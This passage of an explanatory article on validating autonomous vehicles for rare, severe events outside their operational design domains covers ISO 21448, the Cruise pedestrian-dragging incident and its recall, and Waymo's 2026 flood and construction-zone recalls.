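# Validating autonomous vehicles and robots for rare, severe events outside their defined operating domains

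## What does it mean to validate a robot for an operating domain?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver within stated conditions. Those conditions are its operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather, times and places it was designed for. Validation means showing, with evidence, that the system will be acceptably safe in real use. Developers of delivery robots, farm machines and other mobile robots face the same task.

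Validation is hardest in an open environment, a place such as a public street where the operator cannot control or fully list the users, objects and conditions. Some of the worst harms there come from events that nobody included in the description of the domain, such as a vehicle moving while a person is trapped under it. These events are so rare that a long test programme can finish without one occurring.

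### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether engineers built the system to its specification, while validation checks whether a system built to that specification is safe in real use. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of adaptive cruise control with an incomplete specification of following distance, which leaves the car too close to the one ahead. Such a car can pass verification by holding the specified gap perfectly, and only validation would show that the gap was wrong.

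An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with broken parts and coding errors and assumes that the intended function is itself safe. ISO 21448 drops that assumption. Developers following it set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per so many kilometres, and validation has to give enough confidence that the system will meet it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's own example, an emergency braking system. The criterion in that example is that the system must brake without reason no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

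### A domain on paper

Waymo runs driverless taxis in California. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours. It includes all rain and fog, and the only weather condition that rules out driverless operation is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". A map defines the area, which Electrek (2026) puts at 18 counties, 12 in Northern California and six in Southern California.

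The domain began much smaller, covering San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County in December 2022, according to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). In that letter, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved the larger area for paid driverless rides. Waymo can also narrow the limits for some or all of its vehicles at any time, so the fleet may be operating within tighter limits than the ODD sets.

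Compare a toy example. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, separates the operational domain, which is the whole world a vehicle might meet, from the ODD, the part of it for which engineers designed the system. He then writes an ODD as three statements: the road is a motorway (S₁), no pedestrian is present (S₂), and the speed is at most 60 km/h (S₃). Each statement is true or false at a time *t* and a place (*x*, *y*), and the vehicle is inside its ODD only when

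S₁(*t*, *x*, *y*) ∧ S₂(*t*, *x*, *y*) ∧ S₃(*t*, *x*, *y*)

is true, where ∧ means "and". If someone climbs the barrier and walks onto the motorway, S₂ becomes false, and the vehicle has left its ODD without doing anything at all. Under Waymo's much wider ODD the same pedestrian is an ordinary part of the domain. A narrow ODD puts many hard cases outside by definition. A wide one takes them in, and the developer then owes evidence about them.

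Neither list is itself evidence of safety. In a note to its definition of the ODD, ISO explains that "designed" means "specified", so the ODD describes the conditions the developer intended the system to handle. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which applies the idea to farm machines, also warns against "fuzzy" boundaries. "Widespread" snow seems to be one, because Waymo's statement doesn't specify how deep the snow must be or how much of the road it must cover.

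### Frequency times severity

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Usually, the two are multiplied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robotaxi fleet bruises someone once every 100,000 miles and kills someone once every 100 million miles, and that a death counts as 1,000 times the harm of a bruise. Over 100 million miles, the fleet causes on average 1,000 bruises and one death, so the rare event contributes as much expected harm as the common one.

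A test programme should record about ten bruises and 0.01 deaths in a million miles. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of recording none is about 99 percent. If the true death rate were ten times higher, total expected harm would rise from 2,000 units to 11,000, but the same million miles would still pass without a death about nine times out of ten. Most of the error in an estimate of total harm can therefore come from deaths that are too rare to appear in the test record.

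Staging the severe case on a test track provides only part of the missing evidence. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario (a described sequence of scenes and actions used as a test case), from macroscopic risk, the average rate of harm to society. A track test helps assess microscopic risk, but it doesn't show how often the scenario occurs, which also affects macroscopic risk.

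Researchers also disagree about whether to multiply probability by severity at all. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, asked in a lecture what a near-zero probability times a catastrophic consequence should equal. He and the law professor William Widen have proposed treating safety as a set of constraints, only one of which limits total risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) imagines a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would reject it even though expected harm falls. That seems right, so while we can use the arithmetic above to find the risks that testing would miss, we can't use it to decide who may be made to bear them.

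### Known and unknown, safe and hazardous

ISO 21448 covers harm from systems in which nothing has broken. Such harm arises from a functional insufficiency, which is a limitation in what engineers specified or in what the technology can do. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the limitation into a hazard. In ISO's example, a car on a highway brakes hard because its emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The poor classification is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition. Adding a duplicate part does not remove the limitation because, as the software firm itemis points out, a second camera of the same type has the same limitation as the first.

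The standard sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether developers know of them and whether the system behaves safely in them. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes an automated vehicle passing a row of parked cars as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The examples below apply the four areas to this scenario, with details invented for illustration.

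| Area | Example beside the parked cars | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1: known, safe | An adult steps out well ahead, and the vehicle stops in every test | Engineers keep the test and repeat it after changes |
| 2: known, hazardous | An adult steps out too close for the brakes at the planned speed | Engineers lower the speed beside parked cars |
| 3: unknown, hazardous | A child crouches to pick something up, the software misses the shape, and nobody has thought to test it | Someone has to discover the case |
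| 4: unknown, safe | A person steps out carrying a mirror; nobody has tried it, but the vehicle would stop | Nothing urgent |

Much of the work under the standard aims to shrink area 3, mostly by moving scenarios into area 2, where engineers can act on them. Betschinske and colleagues note that the methods recommended for known scenarios lean towards verification, while those for unknown ones include exploratory driving and long-term fleet testing. Nobody can count the scenarios in area 3, because a scenario leaves the area once it is found. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that searches for area 3 scenarios for a navigating robot. It generates layouts with blocked views, clutter and narrow passages, runs them in a simulator, and flags a layout as area 3 when the robot breaks a safety limit. Each flag is useful, but the number of flags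 is a poor guide to how many such layouts remain.

### Stopping, and asking for help

When a trip cannot or should not continue, a driverless vehicle is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. Leaving the ODD is one reason to enter this condition. Where the vehicle stops can vary. In examples from Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault pulls onto the hard shoulder of a highway, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged lidar, its laser ranging sensor, stops where it is.

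The term "minimal risk condition" (MRC) promises more safety than its definition requires. In a 2022 piece for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith asked whether a stop in a live traffic lane can count as one. If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, no driving system could reach the shoulder, and stopping in the lane is the best available outcome. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best that the damaged ADS can do, but a working one would have reached the shoulder. Smith wanted separate terms for the state that the ADS can attain and the state that one should expect of it. Without the distinction, he argued, the requirement becomes circular, since a system always attains whatever it can attain. The gap between name and definition also affects reporting. *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026),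 a comment on draft United Nations rules by SAE, the engineering society that publishes the levels of driving automation, notes that the draft does not require a report when a vehicle completes its stop in an unsafe place.

The vehicle may also request remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise or authorise it without continuously driving it. BSI (2023) excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from the term, and the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) likewise describes guidance and suggestions without direct control. A remote assistant is therefore no substitute for a driver who is ready to brake. Koopman, in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, says the danger is that the vehicle's software misreads its surroundings and doesn't request help.

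### Three ways to be outside the domain

People say that an accident happened "outside the domain" when they mean quite different things.

"Outside the ODD" may refer to *excluded conditions*, which the ODD rules out, as snow settling across the roads would be for Waymo. A vehicle already on the road can still meet an excluded condition, and Koopman and Widen give the example of sudden torrential rain on a day with a sunny forecast. Without a human driver to notice such conditions and respond, the ADS has to do both, so they argue that any definition of safety should include enforcing the ODD. ISO 21448 already partly addresses this, because its hazard analysis extends beyond the ODD, as Betschinske and colleagues point out.

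Or they may mean *untested conditions*, which the ODD includes but nobody modelled or tried. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that no one can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, even though the ODD sets the limits within which the system has to work. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. A building site on a city street in fair weather meets every condition of an ODD like Waymo's. Koopman and Widen also suspect that many such hazards exist, each very rare. If so, removing the ones already found may leave much of the risk in place.

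*Changed conditions* are those that were different when the developer validated the system. For example, a city may rebuild a junction, or a new type of scooter may become common. The wording of the ODD is still accurate, but the test results behind it are out of date. Shakeri notes more generally that the operational domain is not static and that new classes of object can appear in it.

Each kind of case needs a different remedy. More testing in permitted conditions does little for a vehicle whose software fails to detect the snow, and a perfect snow detector would not have helped with the concrete. Changed conditions require monitoring after release, which ISO 21448 covers in a separate clause. Widening an ODD to include rural roads, for example, moves those roads from the excluded category to the untested one until someone tests them. Waymo says it completes a validation process before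 starting driverless operation in any new area. Because its ODD has so few exclusions left, most future surprises should come from untested or changed conditions.

### Entrapment

The word covers a person pinned under or against a robot, a person unable to get out of one, and a robot stuck in a dangerous place, such as a railway crossing.

All three are rare and any of them can be severe, so they are the kind of event for which testing provides the weakest statistical evidence. The ODD's conditions also give little warning of them, because road type, speed limit, weather, time of day and location are the same just before and just after a person goes under the vehicle.

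These events differ from most crashes because the robot's next action can make the harm worse. Koopman and Widen recount the best-known case, in which another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath. Smith discusses where a vehicle should stop. The shoulder is better than the traffic lane in nearly every other situation, but when a person is under the car, it is better to stay in the lane because pulling over injures them further.

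Staying put is not always the right response. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion partly because stalled vehicles might block trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power outage of December 2025. A vehicle stopped on a track has to move off it. The right response for people inside may depend on whether they can open the door and whether it is safe to step out. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during operational disruptions, and the company described its incident response teams, operational measures and communications with riders. How well these procedures work for a passenger who cannot get out has to be tested separately. The right action depends on the kind of entrapment, and the robot may have to identify it using sensors that the collision has just damaged or that never had a view of the space under the vehicle.

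## What happened when robotaxis trapped pedestrians?

A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The incident has the most detailed public record of any case in which a driverless vehicle moved with a person underneath, mostly because Cruise paid for two investigations and released the reports. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in January 2024.

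Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, and the public copy of its report has long passages blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines of the two reports and added his own analysis. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

### The collision, second by second

Shortly before 9:30 pm, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light at Market Street, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped into it against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, apparently signalling to oncoming traffic.

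The table counts seconds from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Time (s) | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The robotaxi starts tracking the pedestrian | Slowing for the red light |
| −7.9 | She steps into the far crosswalk | About 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | About 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
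| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her, and recognises her only intermittently afterwards | About 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Falling |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | Rising to 7.7 mph |
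| 5.8 | The software registers a wheel problem and starts to stop the car | Falling |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the car had to brake at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting her. The brake command came about half a second after that point, and by then the car had covered about 14 of the 21.5 feet. It slowed by only half a mile per hour before hitting her. Earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

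A system would have had to react the instant she landed to use that last chance. The two seconds before that seem more important. Going by the speeds in the timeline, the robotaxi was roughly 75 feet from the eventual point of contact when the Nissan hit her, and it could stop in less than a third of that distance. Its software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it used those predictions only to check whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, and didn't consider what might follow if they hit each other. The stopping distance Exponent reports seems to suggest that the robotaxi could have avoided the second impact by reacting to the first, although Exponent concludes that the second impact "may not have been avoidable" even then.

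A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent estimates that drivers usually take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to brake. But it found that the robotaxi did worse after the collision than an alert driver would have, because such a driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

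### Why the car moved again

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car had what ISO 21448 calls functional insufficiencies, and Koopman classifies the case the same way.

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated the severity and chose a manoeuvre accordingly. One input was which part of the car had been hit. The software inferred this from where it had tracked the other object just before contact, but its tracking was poor in this case. The woman had tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof before falling into the lane. By the time she was at the robotaxi's bumper, the lidars could detect little of her except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. Koopman attributes this to the car's body blocking its sensors' view of the area close to it. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although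 the car had hit her head-on and run over her.

A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered what Cruise called an "outermost lane stop", meant to move the car out of active traffic to a minimal risk condition. The car was already in the outermost lane, so staying where it was would have met this requirement. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the spot. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

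Better pedestrian recognition would not have prevented this, because the software's error was about where she was. When choosing its response, the software treated anything other than a vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user, so it was already treating the collision as one with a person. Koopman thinks this makes the design harder to defend, because Cruise had built a car that could drive on by itself after hitting something it treated as a person.

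The woman's feet and lower legs stayed in view of the left side camera for the next seven seconds, so the evidence needed to correct the error was available. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

The car instead stopped because her body resisted its motion, which triggered the traction control at 3.8 seconds. The left rear wheel then fell out of step with the other three, and at 5.8 seconds the software put the car into a degraded state, a mode intended for malfunctions, and brought it to a halt. Quinn Emanuel says the car could otherwise have kept looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block. Exponent calls the halt "immediate", but Koopman replies that Cruise's own documents describe this state as a gradual slowing, which fits the three seconds the car took to stop.

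Outsiders can't check how the software would have handled a slightly different impact, because much of the detail on how it ranked collisions and matched them to manoeuvres is blacked out.

### What the remote staff saw

Contractors staffed Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. The car sent them a three-second clip of the collision, and they had live video and sound within about five seconds of the impact. By then the car had been moving again for up to three seconds. One operator recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

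An operator could have shortened the dragging only by understanding the scene and ordering a stop within about a second, before the wheel problem ended the manoeuvre. The video also seems to have been slightly delayed. More importantly, the car moved without waiting for advice. Koopman thinks a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision is worth the disruption to traffic.

The operators' words are second-hand, from notes that a Cruise employee took about a week later. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only in December, after company-wide layoffs. One declined an interview and the other didn't respond. The notes also conflict with Exponent's technical report about where the pedestrian was just before the robotaxi ran over her. An operator described her as "flung onto hood of AV", and Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on the hood. Exponent concluded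 from the car's video and sensor data that she was lying in the road.

Remote assistance was more useful after the car had made its final stop. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the collision and used the car's connection to tell the operators to keep it still. A bystander had called the emergency services. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise had called them, although the operators knew that someone was hurt.

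### The recall

Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lists the recall as 23E-086. The recall covered 950 driving systems, all of which had the defect. Cruise or GM owned all the cars, so there were no outside owners to notify.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traces the defect to the "Collision Detection Subsystem", which detected collisions and determined how the car responded. The response depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay put. Cruise acknowledged that the subsystem could wrongly make the car pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

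To find out how often this might happen, Cruise searched its past driving data and ran extensive simulations of similar situations. The review took about three weeks. On 26 October, Cruise concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it paused its driverless fleet the same day.

The ends of that range differ by a factor of ten, and the recall report doesn't explain how Cruise arrived at either. It doesn't give the number of comparable cases in the data or define a "risk of serious injury". Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If such collisions occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in that distance would be about 5 percent at the low rate and 39 percent at the high one. So the collision of 2 October doesn't refute the estimate, though it makes the low rate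 look a bit optimistic. Even at the high rate, a test programme covering the same distance would more likely than not have missed the problem.

Cruise responded with a software update and said that with it the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. It installed the update on its supervised test fleet but published no test results showing how the update handled other impacts, such as one that trapped a person further back along the car.

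### What Cruise told its regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, and a company lawyer preparing to brief NHTSA called it the "biggest issue". Quinn Emanuel found that the staff meant to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions, without describing the dragging themselves. During the call, a poor internet connection kept interrupting the video, so the NHTSA officials never saw all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

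According to notes from the same call, an official asked whether the remote staff could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and whether the sensors could. Cruise's director of systems integrity answered yes to both. The cameras had recorded her legs, but Exponent later found that the driving software never classified or tracked her after the impact. A regulator who heard only "yes" could easily have concluded that the car could recognise a trapped person.

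Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. Its written report that day left out the dragging, although NHTSA's rules require an account of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who said he hadn't heard about the dragging wrote the draft. Company policy required a deputy general counsel and the communications director to approve it, and Koopman points out that both did. The ten-day report repeated the account and added that there were no updates. Only the third report, in November, mentioned the dragging, after GM had urged Cruise to look at the matter more carefully.

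By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Penalties followed over the next year:

- The CPUC fined the company $112,500 for failing to provide complete information, as reported in EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors' Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations*.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in a consent order of September 2024, along with at least two years of closer oversight. Cruise maintained that it had made a reasonable review in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.
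- In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms.

In that last settlement, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, which is hard to reconcile with the settlement. The firm had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the regulators, and it described its document review as unfinished.

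NHTSA had also opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. The agency analysed data in which Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case on 14 January 2025. Five were collisions, three of them with injuries, and the car had taken avoiding action in all five. NHTSA did not decide whether the cars had been cautious enough. It closed the case because the recall dealt with behaviour after a collision and because Cruise had ceased operations, with none of its driving software left on public roads.

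### Was it an edge case?

The day after the collision, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the fleet should stop driving until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify stopping, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the collision an extremely rare event and an "edge case". In the recall report a month later, Cruise still called it a "singular incident".

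Koopman accepts that the other driver behaved badly but argues that Cruise's design choices made the outcome worse. Before the impact, the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. After the other vehicle hit her a few feet away, the robotaxi continued at about the same speed, and it effectively stopped accounting for her once its software lost track of her. Koopman also thinks that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, since a person in the car could have kept it from moving again.

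The robotaxi's early acceleration is a less serious failing than its decision to move again. The woman had left the robotaxi's lane about four and a half seconds before she was thrown back into it, so the early acceleration mattered only because it left less time to react later. The decision to move again followed from a rule that Cruise had written in advance, and it "undoubtedly", in Koopman's word, made her injuries much worse. He guesses that criticism of stalled robotaxis for blocking traffic had encouraged such rules.

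Whether the Cruise event counts as rare depends heavily on how one describes it. A pedestrian flying over one car and landing in front of another is certainly rare. But a person could also end up lying close to the bumper, where the lidars detect objects poorly, by tripping or falling off a bicycle, and the recall report uses this broader description. The collision's rarity is also a weak defence of how the car responded, because Cruise did not need to foresee the Nissan's involvement to ask what the car would do if it got the location of an impact wrong.

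Even rare collisions happen regularly in a large enough fleet. At Cruise's estimated rate, robotaxis driving 100 million miles a year would have between one and ten such collisions annually. Vogt didn't have that estimate when he decided to keep the cars on the road. It arrived three weeks later, and Cruise gave it as one of its reasons for stopping them.

### Zhuzhou, and the cases of 2026

Another pedestrian became trapped under a robotaxi on 6 December 2025, in the Chinese city of Zhuzhou. The car belonged to Hello, a bike-sharing company that had entered the robotaxi business in June and started trials in the city in August. Zhou and Lin, in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*, describe footage of the car stopped at a crosswalk while bystanders and police lifted it off a person. The crash put two pedestrians in intensive care,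 according to VnExpress' *China's first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care*. An industry insider quoted in Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) thought it might be the first known robotaxi accident in China to cause serious injury.

There is no public timeline of the collision, so it isn't known whether the car moved after contact, its software detected the person underneath, or remote staff were watching. Residents told Zhou and Lin that days of heavy street-sprinkling had left the roads slick. That could have lengthened the car's stopping distance, but nobody has shown that it did.

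On 28 November, a week before the pedestrian was trapped, a passenger in Zhuzhou reported that her Hello robotaxi had hit another vehicle and then driven on for roughly 200 metres to her destination. She noticed no sign of a remote takeover, but customer service told her that a safety operator had intervened. If her account is right, a Hello car had already failed to remain stopped after a collision, but this rests on one passenger's word.

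Hello suspended its driverless service in the city. Police later collected evidence from the company and commissioned technical tests of the vehicle, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* (2026). The service was still suspended when that entry was created in June 2026. Neither the test results nor any finding of fault has been published. A lawyer told Zhou and Lin that proving a supplier had knowingly deployed a defective system would require internal data that outsiders rarely see. In San Francisco, such data came out because Cruise had lost its permits and wanted them back. VnExpress also noted that Chinese authorities had reportedly asked every robotaxi operator to describe its emergency procedures.

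The entrapments reported in China in 2026 involved passengers. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan on 31 March, trapping some riders for up to 90 minutes. Some couldn't open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. In Shenzhen in October, a Pony.ai robotaxi caught a passenger's hand and caused minor injuries. *Hand Caught in Autonomous Vehicle?* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that police reviewed the full video and ruled it an accidental event rather than a traffic collision, while Pony.ai blamed the passenger.

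## Which assumptions about operating domains fail on open roads?

An ODD lists conditions such as roads, speeds and weather. Anyone who approves a service based on that list also relies on assumptions it doesn't state. Cruise, for example, assumed its software would correctly identify which part of the car had hit someone. Between December 2025 and November 2026, five broader assumptions failed in incidents in the United States and China. Most of the incidents involved Waymo, but it runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the US and has to file public reports on its recalls, so its share of them isn't evidence that its cars are worse than its competitors'.

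### A car that detects a hazard will avoid it

Suppose a developer decides that its cars must never drive through deep water. The obvious test is to show the detector hundreds of wet and flooded roads and count its mistakes. If it does well, the developer may consider the problem solved, assuming that a car that detects the water won't drive into it.

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo in San Antonio encountered a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. It detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio (2026) reported, and nobody was hurt.

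Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 of its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and estimated that all of them had the defect. On faster roads, the system might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross. The filing gives no cause. Engineers may have considered slowing down a reasonable compromise when the depth was uncertain, because a sudden stop on a fast road risks a rear-end collision and most standing water is shallow. This is a guess, but if it is right, they underestimated the danger of deep water.

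The chance of a safe outcome is the chance of detecting the water multiplied by the chance of then responding correctly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the detector finds 95 percent of deep water, and that the car responds correctly on slow streets, where 70 percent of the encounters happen, but incorrectly on fast roads. The car then avoids 66.5 percent of the deep water it meets. A perfect detector would raise this only to 70 percent, while correcting the response would raise it to 95 percent. A safer assumption is that detection and response can each fail, and that the response may vary with speed, traffic and the software's confidence in its depth estimate. Engineers would then test the whole sequence, from water on the road to where the car stops, at every speed limit in the ODD.

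Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to use weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from areas where and when fast roads were more likely to be flooded. The regulator's reply of 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), listed the permanent remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report.

Keeping cars away from floods works only if someone knows about the water before the cars reach it. On 20 May, a storm flooded parts of Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. An empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Another Waymo, carrying Atlanta Journal-Constitution videographer Rachael Knudsen, got stuck three times on what is normally a 20-minute trip, by her account in AJC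 (2026). The second time, it entered a flooded road at normal speed. The third time, under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water while other cars were getting through in the next lane. Twice, a customer service agent had to reverse the car out. If her description is correct, the agent's role was closer to remote driving than to remote assistance, which normally means giving the car advice.

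Her account also suggests a broader problem than the one in the recall. The San Antonio car detected the water and slowed. A car that enters a flood at normal speed probably either didn't detect the water or didn't recognize it as a flood, so the incidents in the two cities seem to have exposed different weaknesses. Waymo told the newspaper that weather alerts are only one input to its monitoring. It did not answer a question about flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

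About two weeks before the car went into the creek, floodwater had already stranded another empty Waymo elsewhere in San Antonio, according to a local report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents*. Waymo's chronology of the recall begins on 20 April and omits the earlier incident.

After the Atlanta storm, Waymo halted service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio was already closed. Waymo resumed carrying passengers in San Antonio in September (Karlis, 2026, *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*). By then it had made its alerts react faster to changing weather and had updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust its route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). That description is too brief to tell whether adjusting the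 route includes stopping short of deep water on a fast road, which the software failed to do in April.

### The map matches the road

With a detailed map, a developer can test on the roads its cars will use and count last month's miles on a street as evidence about the same street tonight. Both practices assume that roads change slowly. Any one road usually does, but across a whole service area, some roads are likely to have changed on any given night. In a hypothetical area with 10,000 stretches of road, each closed by crews for one night every two years, about 14 would be closed on an average night, and a large fleet would come across many of them.

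In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The zones were pre-planned, so information about them existed before the cars set out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better procedures for handling closures in place.

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post by one passenger, who wrote that his car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It didn't say how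 many of the cars made each mistake.

Better recognition helps a car that mistakes the cones for something else, but not one that recognises the construction zone and still enters it to avoid some other danger, which is much the same failure as in San Antonio. A driver who could see the cones would not have needed a map update, so better information about planned closures, the kind of improvement Waymo had made after Phoenix, addressed only part of the problem.

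Waymo recalled 3,871 fifth-generation systems in June and installed new software on them between 16 and 29 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down seems the most useful change, because it reduces the harm from a mistake without requiring a confident detection. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more for a car already inside a construction zone.

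Waymo resumed freeway driving in stages from 25 June. In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo replied that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). It also stopped using freeways in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. It had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

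Neither KQED nor ABC News explains why the updated cars entered the coned-off areas. Waymo's point that no one was hurt is fair, but with only three incursions, that could be luck. The workers behind the cones also had no say in whether to take the risk.

A developer would do better to assume that part of the map is wrong every night. Engineers can test for this by giving the car a map that omits a road closure, so that only the signs and cones can stop it. They can also count failures per closure encountered, since the rate per mile looks reassuring mainly because most miles contain no closure.

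### A stopped car is a safe car

If stopping is safe, engineers can end a test once the car stops, and "the vehicle will stop" is an acceptable answer to almost any question about what might go wrong. Regulators can then treat a minimal risk condition as the end of the hazard.

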